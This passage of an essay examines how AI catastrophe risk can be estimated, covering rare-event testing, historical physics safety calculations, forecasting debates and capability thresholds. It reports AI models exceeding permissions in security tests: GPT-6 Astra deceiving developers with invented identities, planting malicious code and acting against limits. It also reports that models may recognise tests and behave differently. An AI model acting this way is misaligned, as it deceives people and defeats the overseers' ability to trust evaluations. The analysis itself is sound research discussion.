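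*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose testers score prompts by how close they bring the model to the harmful output, and one prompt in ten passes a first mark. Among prompts that pass it, one in ten passes a higher mark. After nine such steps, the probabilities multiply to one in a billion, and the testers haven't had to wait for a one-in-a-billion event. The arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's, but here testers can measure every factor, which is an important difference. The paper also proposes a way of scoring such methods that penalises both underestimates, which miss real failures, and overestimates, which waste the time of people checking for failures.

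Researchers can therefore estimate some probabilities far below the 3/n limit. But they have to choose the output and the source of prompts in advance, and nobody can specify a token that would cause a catastrophe.

### What a 29.2% failure rate measures

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported results for GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. During a simulated security test, Astra attacked software without permission. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking.

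This is good evidence that Astra will sometimes ignore limits on what it may do. But 29.2% is the share of runs in one simulation. To get from there to the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst would need to know how often people will put the model in a similar situation and how often it will attack with the filters on. If the filters stopped 99 attacks in 100, the rate would fall to about 0.3%. The analyst would also need the probability that an attack on a piece of software leads to a catastrophe, and nobody has data on that.

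The rate also depends heavily on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran Astra and Sol through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour for Astra, or about 0.06% of tasks, and 73 for Sol, or about 0.13%. Astra looks about twice as safe as Sol in OpenAI's simulation but more than four times as dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in ordinary office work and badly in a hacking exercise.

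GPT-5.5's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the other two percentages, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 6% for GPT-5.5's rate, almost the same as the rate AISI observed for Sol.

An average across several models can also mislead. In August, AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of another exercise, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions.

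### Models that recognise a test

A clean test is evidence about later use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Unlike a flight computer, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have changed its behaviour after detecting signs of a simulation. The true rate could be higher or lower, since a model might behave better when someone seems to be watching, or worse when nobody seems able to get hurt. OpenAI acknowledges the same limitation in its own tests.

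Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99.9% of tests. If it shows no bad behaviour in 3 million tests, only the 3,000 it didn't recognise are informative about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The 3/n rule should therefore use those 3,000 tests, which puts the rate of bad behaviour below one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. If the model recognises every test, there is no useful bound. Testers don't know what share of tests a model has recognised, and a more capable model will probably recognise more.

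Showing that a model is dangerous can cost much less than showing that it is safe. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The earlier calculation, applied to successes instead of failures, rules out a success rate below about 78%. At the median cost of $168 an attempt, the 12 attempts cost roughly $2,000. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take 3 million attempts without a success, which would cost about $500 million at the same price per attempt.

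Even then, the model might succeed with better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these among AISI's reasons for thinking models could do better than they did in its test. But the break-in was also easier than a real one, because no security staff were watching the network and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network, but not how often it could break into a well-guarded company.

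### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists couldn't safely test whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, so they had to rely on calculation. In 1942 one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy, the reaction could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible.

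Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known technical report on the question. It is dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test, although the work had begun earlier. The report compares the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. The three physicists gave a safety margin but no probability. They recommended more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

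The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led part of the bomb project. Tegmark named his proposed constant after Compton. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit amounts to an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives.

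There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck published it 14 years after the test, the technical report contains no such probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived one from a comparison of energy gains and losses. Compton's memoir, published three years before Buck's account, describes the fear without giving the figure. Bethe later denied that there had been any real chance of ignition. Compton may have offered the number only as the largest risk he would have accepted, rather than as an estimate of the actual risk.

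The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but their successors seriously underestimated the power of a bomb in 1954. The Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers had wrongly left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers made this mistake even though they knew the stakes and were working in one of the best-understood sciences.

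### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall probability is

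10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the report's figure even smaller would hardly help. If the calculation had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the total would fall by only 0.1%.

A one-in-1,000 chance of serious error is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who also try hard to be accurate, make mistakes in about 1 to 2% of drug doses. A calculation can also be wrong when nobody has made a mistake. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, far too low, because no one yet knew about heat from radioactive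 decay.

An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but if the calculated risk is below one in a billion, correcting for this can lower it by less than one in a billion. With a larger estimate, the correction can substantially raise or lower the figure. For example, suppose an argument puts the risk at 10% and has a 30% chance of being unsound. If the risk would be 1% without the argument, the overall figure is 7.3%, and if it would be 50%, the overall figure is 22%.

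### The safety of particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, based on evidence that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

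The analysis had a gap. In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report. The new estimate was reassuring, but an argument can be faulty even when its conclusion is true.

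The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the danger, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. First, any black hole the collider made would be so small that it should evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it should keep its electric charge, and any danger from such black holes would already be evident because cosmic rays would have made them too. Third, if black holes lost their charge as well, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one-in-100 chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

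Giddings and Mangano published no overall probability, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Ord and colleagues argued that if the collider may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, then the chance of disaster if it is wrong must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good reason to set that chance so low. Their objection seems somewhat too strict, since an undiscovered error in a safety report doesn't by itself create a way for the Earth to be destroyed. But they were right that physicists should have argued for a figure for the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, as well as for the one in their report.

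### What this means for AI

The physicists had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural experiments, but AI developers have neither for superintelligence. Suppose a company nevertheless calculated that the yearly risk of extinction was one in a billion. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the calculation was wrong, and a 1% risk in that case, the overall risk would be about one in 1,000, or 100,000 times Russell's limit. If the risk given an error were still 1%, the company would have to reduce the chance of an error to about one in a million to meet the limit.

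But the 1% in this example is invented, and someone who thinks superintelligence is basically harmless could replace it with one in a million, which would make the overall risk about one in 10 million. People who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument failed, so the formula can't settle their dispute.

The lack of proof that AI is safe does not support an estimate of 10%. After 30 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, but a perfectly safe system would also pass all 30 trials.

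## Are the published probabilities meaningless or misleading?

Neither calculation nor testing can yet supply the probability of an AI catastrophe, so some critics conclude that an estimate such as "10%" is meaningless. Others accept that it means something but think nobody can estimate the probability well enough to use, and others object mainly to publishing it. These objections need separate answers, because a meaningful estimate can still be useless to a government, and an honest one can still mislead readers.

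### Does the probability exist?

The economist Frank Knight made the classic version of the first complaint in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He called a situation a risk if people can measure the chances, either by reasoning from known possibilities, as with dice, or by counting past cases. He called it an uncertainty if they can do neither because the situation is too unlike any other. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share of them will, so he treats the losses as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no comparable record of past cases. By Knight's standard, an AI catastrophe is an uncertainty, so anyone who gives it a 10% probability is treating an uncertainty as a risk.

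Knight wrote that a businessman estimates how things will turn out and often also judges how likely that estimate is to be right. He denied only that such a judgement counts as a measured chance.

Bayesians, who count degrees of belief as probabilities, reply that beliefs have to obey the same rules as frequencies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will sign a treaty banning superintelligence, and an 80% chance that they won't. He should be willing to pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if they sign, and 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if they don't. If he buys both, he spends £1.10 and gets £1 back whatever happens. He loses money because his two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which breaks the rules of probability even though nobody has ever signed such a treaty.

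But Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the rules only require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, not to match the world. Someone who gives extinction 99% and survival 1% is as consistent as someone who gives them 1% and 99%. The Bayesian reply therefore shows that Hubinger's 10% is a probability, but not that it is a good estimate.

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to close this gap in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a client asking Samotsvety, a very successful forecasting team, whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and the team answering 17%. The team is well calibrated, its figure rises and falls sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on the figure would do better than one who picked a number at random. If a number behaves in every way like the chance of impeachment, Alexander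 sees no reason to call it anything else, though he offers the word "shmrobability" to readers who still object.

This is convincing for impeachment, where anyone can check the team's record. Alexander then gives his own 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 and asks readers to treat it the same way. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so nobody can show that 20% works better than 2% or 60%. He accepts that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in those about politics.

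Alexander also argues that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. Most people find this absurd, which he takes as proof that they know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. He is right that they know something relevant, but the 50% depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Splitting the probability equally between extinction and survival gives extinction 50%, while splitting it equally among extinction, survival under AI rule and survival under human rule gives extinction 33%. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either list.

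### A range instead of a single number

Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% for a coin they know nothing about, and also for a coin they have watched land heads about half the time in 100 tosses. Alexander accepts this because he thinks a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Other philosophers want the belief itself to reflect the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how they replace a single probability with a set of probabilities. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. All the members say 50% for the familiar coin, but their answers for the unknown coin cover everything from 0 to 100%.

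Many people already choose as if they reasoned this way. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. The choices make sense if people prefer bets whose odds they know.

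Someone whose committee members give estimates from 0.1% to 30% for an AI catastrophe can still make a decision when all the estimates lead to the same choice. Every estimate is far above Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, so under his rule she would stop development. If her limit were 1%, some estimates would be above it and others below, and she would have no answer.

Those who prefer a single number reply that the amount of evidence already affects how easily a belief changes. One more head should change your view of the unknown coin considerably but hardly change your view of the familiar one. The philosopher Adam Elga also argues that people who use ranges can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your range for some event is 10% to 80%. One bet wins you $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. Another wins you $15 if it happens and costs you $10 if it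 doesn't. You might refuse each bet because some of the committee expect to lose by it, but taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

A range also needs a justification. If the committee includes every possible opinion, no evidence will change some members' minds, and the range will never narrow. If it leaves some opinions out, somebody has to judge which ones to exclude, and a range of 0.1% to 30% may be no easier to justify than a single figure of 10%.

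In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least one in six, which he calls Belief, and at most four in six, which he calls Plausibility. If you judge only from the sides you have seen, it is one in three. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly like the uncertainty about what is on the unseen sides.

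A single percentage can hide this difference. Take two experts with independent evidence who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each figure means "I don't know", their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%,

because both have found a reason to worry and neither has found a reason not to. If the rest means "I have evidence that it won't happen", one standard rule gives

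(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4%.

A survey that asks only for a probability doesn't show how much of an expert's answer reflects evidence and how much reflects ignorance. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. He recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. He admits that the answers would still be "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that the rules for combining them sometimes give strange results.

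### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) largely agrees with Alexander that people may put probabilities on unique events, but argues that nobody has justified any particular figure for AI extinction well enough to base public policy on it. According to the paper, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust a subjective judgement.

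Narayanan and Kapoor place inductive estimates on a spectrum of reliability. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate because it is less clear which past events to compare them with. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI resembles past events far less than a euro exit does. In their view, we can learn nothing from extinct species or industrial revolutions about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. "Nothing" is a little strong, since they also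 accept that past catastrophes offer qualitative insights, but the thousandfold spread in Freitas-Groff's reference classes supports their main point.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid should hit the Earth. They use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large it would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

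That leaves subjective judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

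Their case also depends on the view that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, the state needs a better reason than a forecaster's hunch to stop a company from releasing an AI model openly. But people exposed to a dangerous technology can ask for reasons too, and Russell puts the burden of proof on developers, a disagreement that a better estimate wouldn't settle.

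Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in October 2026 with a preface saying that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead and that they think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. The original essay accepted extinction forecasts as academic work and recommended forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. It said that extinction forecasts could in principle become reliable too, but that Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect this to happen.

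A reader commenting on the essay adds that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the risk if nobody acts, and then how much a plan to deflect it would help. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already work on making their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

Estimates that disagree widely can still be useful, though, if they call for much the same response. A commenter on Hanania's article thought this was true of a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction. That seems right, but many of the tournament's forecasts were far below 2%, and it is much less clear that a chance of one in 100,000 calls for the same response as 17%.

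### What forecasting records show

In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the common complaint that a figure such as 17% is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. They rounded the forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories. The forecasts became less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters, so the finer distinctions had contained real information. But the questions were about matters such as elections and conflicts, mostly over months, and the researchers could score a great many forecasts against what happened. Their result doesn't show that the difference between 0.38% and 0.5% for extinction by 2100 contains any information.

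The 2022 tournament provides the closest test for AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

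| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results surely aren't independent, because they all reflect the same general advance in language models. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio may be closer to that for a single result, two to four to one. Forecasters also overestimated technological progress in some cases. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions,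 superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no connection between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a connection might still appear when more of them have answers in 2030. For now, the tournament gives no reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

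The results are evidence that experts forecast better than the public. A sample of educated members of the public did about as badly as the bottom 3% of tournament participants. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat assuming that the trend would continue. For superintelligence, nobody knows which trend to extend.

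### Why a good record says little about extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how little a forecaster's record on common events reveals about their accuracy on rare ones. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always states it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. To be confident that the first is better, one would need around 100 million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or around a trillion using the Brier score, both common scoring methods.

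A tester could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks by choosing the right questions, so they go too far in concluding that nobody can. Suppose a cautious forecaster says 1% for each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one happening, so seeing none would suggest that she overestimates. A few hundred well-chosen questions would therefore replace the 100 million ordinary ones otherwise needed. Telling a true chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions.

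This test would show whether she exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether she understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare her to an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

Nobody can score extinction forecasts directly either, because people can only check them if humanity survives. Whoever gave the lowest probability will then get the best score, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky. The 2022 tournament partly avoided this problem by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. In a study of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when there is little evidence, because people can then score well by guessing what everyone else will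 say. Future participants can also start from the published medians, so the forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate.

They also make a weaker objection, that scoring encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. In a footnote they explain that this score rewards people for reporting the mean of their possible estimates, when the median may be closer to what they really believe. But when someone doesn't know which of several estimates is right, as with the patient who has one of two diseases, the mean is the correct answer, so the score hasn't inflated the forecast.

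### Do the numbers mislead?

Most critics who wrote after Hubinger's post were more interested in how the figure affects readers than in scoring it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of rain is based on physics and long records, and the chance of dying in a plane crash is based on a century of flights. Readers who see a percent sign on Hubinger's figure may assume that he measured something too, but in her view only his reputation supports it.

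Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a similar complaint, and adds that Hubinger graduated only in 2019 and that no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. The point about the lack of a record is much better than the one about Hubinger's graduation date. Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and finds the same figure reasonable, but his long career doesn't settle the matter either if nobody is an expert on extinction.

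Alexander defends quoting experts' figures. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe to reporting that climate scientists believe in global warming. Each statement shows that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing, though neither is itself an argument. The comparison leaves out how widely climate scientists agree and the fact that others have checked their calculations. Bengio's 20% is some evidence, but a reader who sees only that figure won't know how many of his colleagues disagree.

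The published probabilities have confused some readers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a P(doom) of 15% and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report this, would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Even critics misstate the forecasts. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same mistake and asks whether there is any point in paying into a pension.

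Gold recommends warning people without numbers. Hubinger's post already contained such a warning, that AI "could kill all humans", but "could" covers any probability from one in a billion to near certainty. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office responsible, had about 65% in mind. His colleagues had been able to agree to the phrase only because it hid their disagreement. When he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

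Later research supports this. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the United Nations climate panel, which gives phrases such as "very unlikely" official numerical meanings. Many readers understood the phrases quite differently, usually as closer to 50%, but they did better when the numbers appeared beside the words. Readers also seem able to cope with uncertain figures. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted a statistic only slightly less when it came with a numerical range. However, their examples were facts such as unemployment rates, and a range around a measured fact is easier to understand than a range around a belief about the future.

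Dropping the numbers would probably hide the disagreement about AI without reducing it. Some of the confusion about the numbers comes from the label P(doom), which people use for many different events. A January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop talking about p doom*, called the term actively harmful for this reason, though its writer was himself worried about the risk. Defining the event would remove that confusion, but not the false impression that somebody has calculated the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence alongside the figure, which would help with both problems.

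### Do they distract from other dangers?

Harford fears that the prospect of extinction by AI has distracted people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Shendruk contrasts that prospect with harms that AI is already causing. One database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal (2026) think the debate should be about people misusing AI. They point out that a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there aren't enough usable warheads. They argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

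That is a good reason to ask about smaller catastrophes too, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction crowds them out. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments measured people's views shortly after reading, not how newspapers fill their pages or legislators spend their time, which is where attention really is limited.

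Another worry is that even a tiny probability of extinction can seem decisive. A 0.01% chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) complains that almost any sacrifice then looks tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Their objection is strongest when someone has chosen the probability without evidence. But leaving the probability unstated doesn't lower the stakes, and stating it at least lets critics challenge it.

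Harford also doubts that an accurate figure would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. A government that somehow knew the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 10% would still have to find out whether to expect a plague, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

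### Claims that the risk is close to zero

Everything that makes an estimate of 10% hard to justify also applies to 0.001%, as Hinton in effect told Huang. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who dismiss the danger because nobody can estimate it are confusing what we can know with what is likely. He says that being unable to estimate something well "doesn't mean it can't kill us".

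Some critics don't apply their doubts evenly. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are influenced by what we want to be true, and she has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters, who gave low figures, are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, including that worried people are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They mention reasons for underestimating it only in a footnote, where they call those reasons less persuasive and say that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that the direction of a change is easier to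 judge than its size, but their opponents could say the same about slowing AI down.

People disagree about which claim is extraordinary, so the rule that "extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence" doesn't settle the matter either. Some people find it extraordinary to claim that a computer program will kill everyone, and others to claim that people can build something much smarter than themselves and be almost certain to stay in charge of it. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe needs evidence that favours catastrophe by 11 to 1 to reach 10%, and evidence that favours safety by about 10,000 to 1 to get down to one in a million. Someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence that favours catastrophe by more than 100,000 to 1 to reach 10%. Neither Hubinger nor Huang has said what probability he started with, so readers can't tell how much evidence either would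 need.

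## What can regulators and companies do without an agreed probability?

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to permit while people like Hubinger and Huang still disagree about the risk. So far, most of their rules don't use a probability. Some tie safeguards to what an AI system can do, and others require a risk rating expressed in words or a written argument that the system is safe enough. A decision-maker can also ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a particular precaution.

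### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, used in place of a direct measure of risk. Similarly, American nuclear regulators set a goal for core damage because deaths are harder to predict. Testers can look for a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it, and people who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that a system is able to break into computers.

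OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is Critical. On 1 September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at this level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Testers can check most of this, though "many" and "well-protected" leave some room for argument.

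OpenAI acted on the threshold before it was sure that Astra had reached it, and nobody had to settle the probability of a catastrophe first. On 7 August the company decided that the model might have critical abilities. It then monitored all of Astra's work with tools and kept much of that work on hold until it could move the work to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

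OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI rates this model Critical too (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). A model at this level needs stronger safeguards, and someone has to judge whether they are strong enough.

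Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

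A model's ability is only one factor in the risk. In the simple formula for misuse, the probability of harm also depends on how often people misuse the ability and how often the misuse succeeds. If two models both reach the CB-1 threshold, but one is open to everybody and the other only to 50 vetted laboratories, the first is surely more dangerous.

A company also can't set a threshold for an ability it hasn't thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most had made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. The companies concentrated on familiar categories of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

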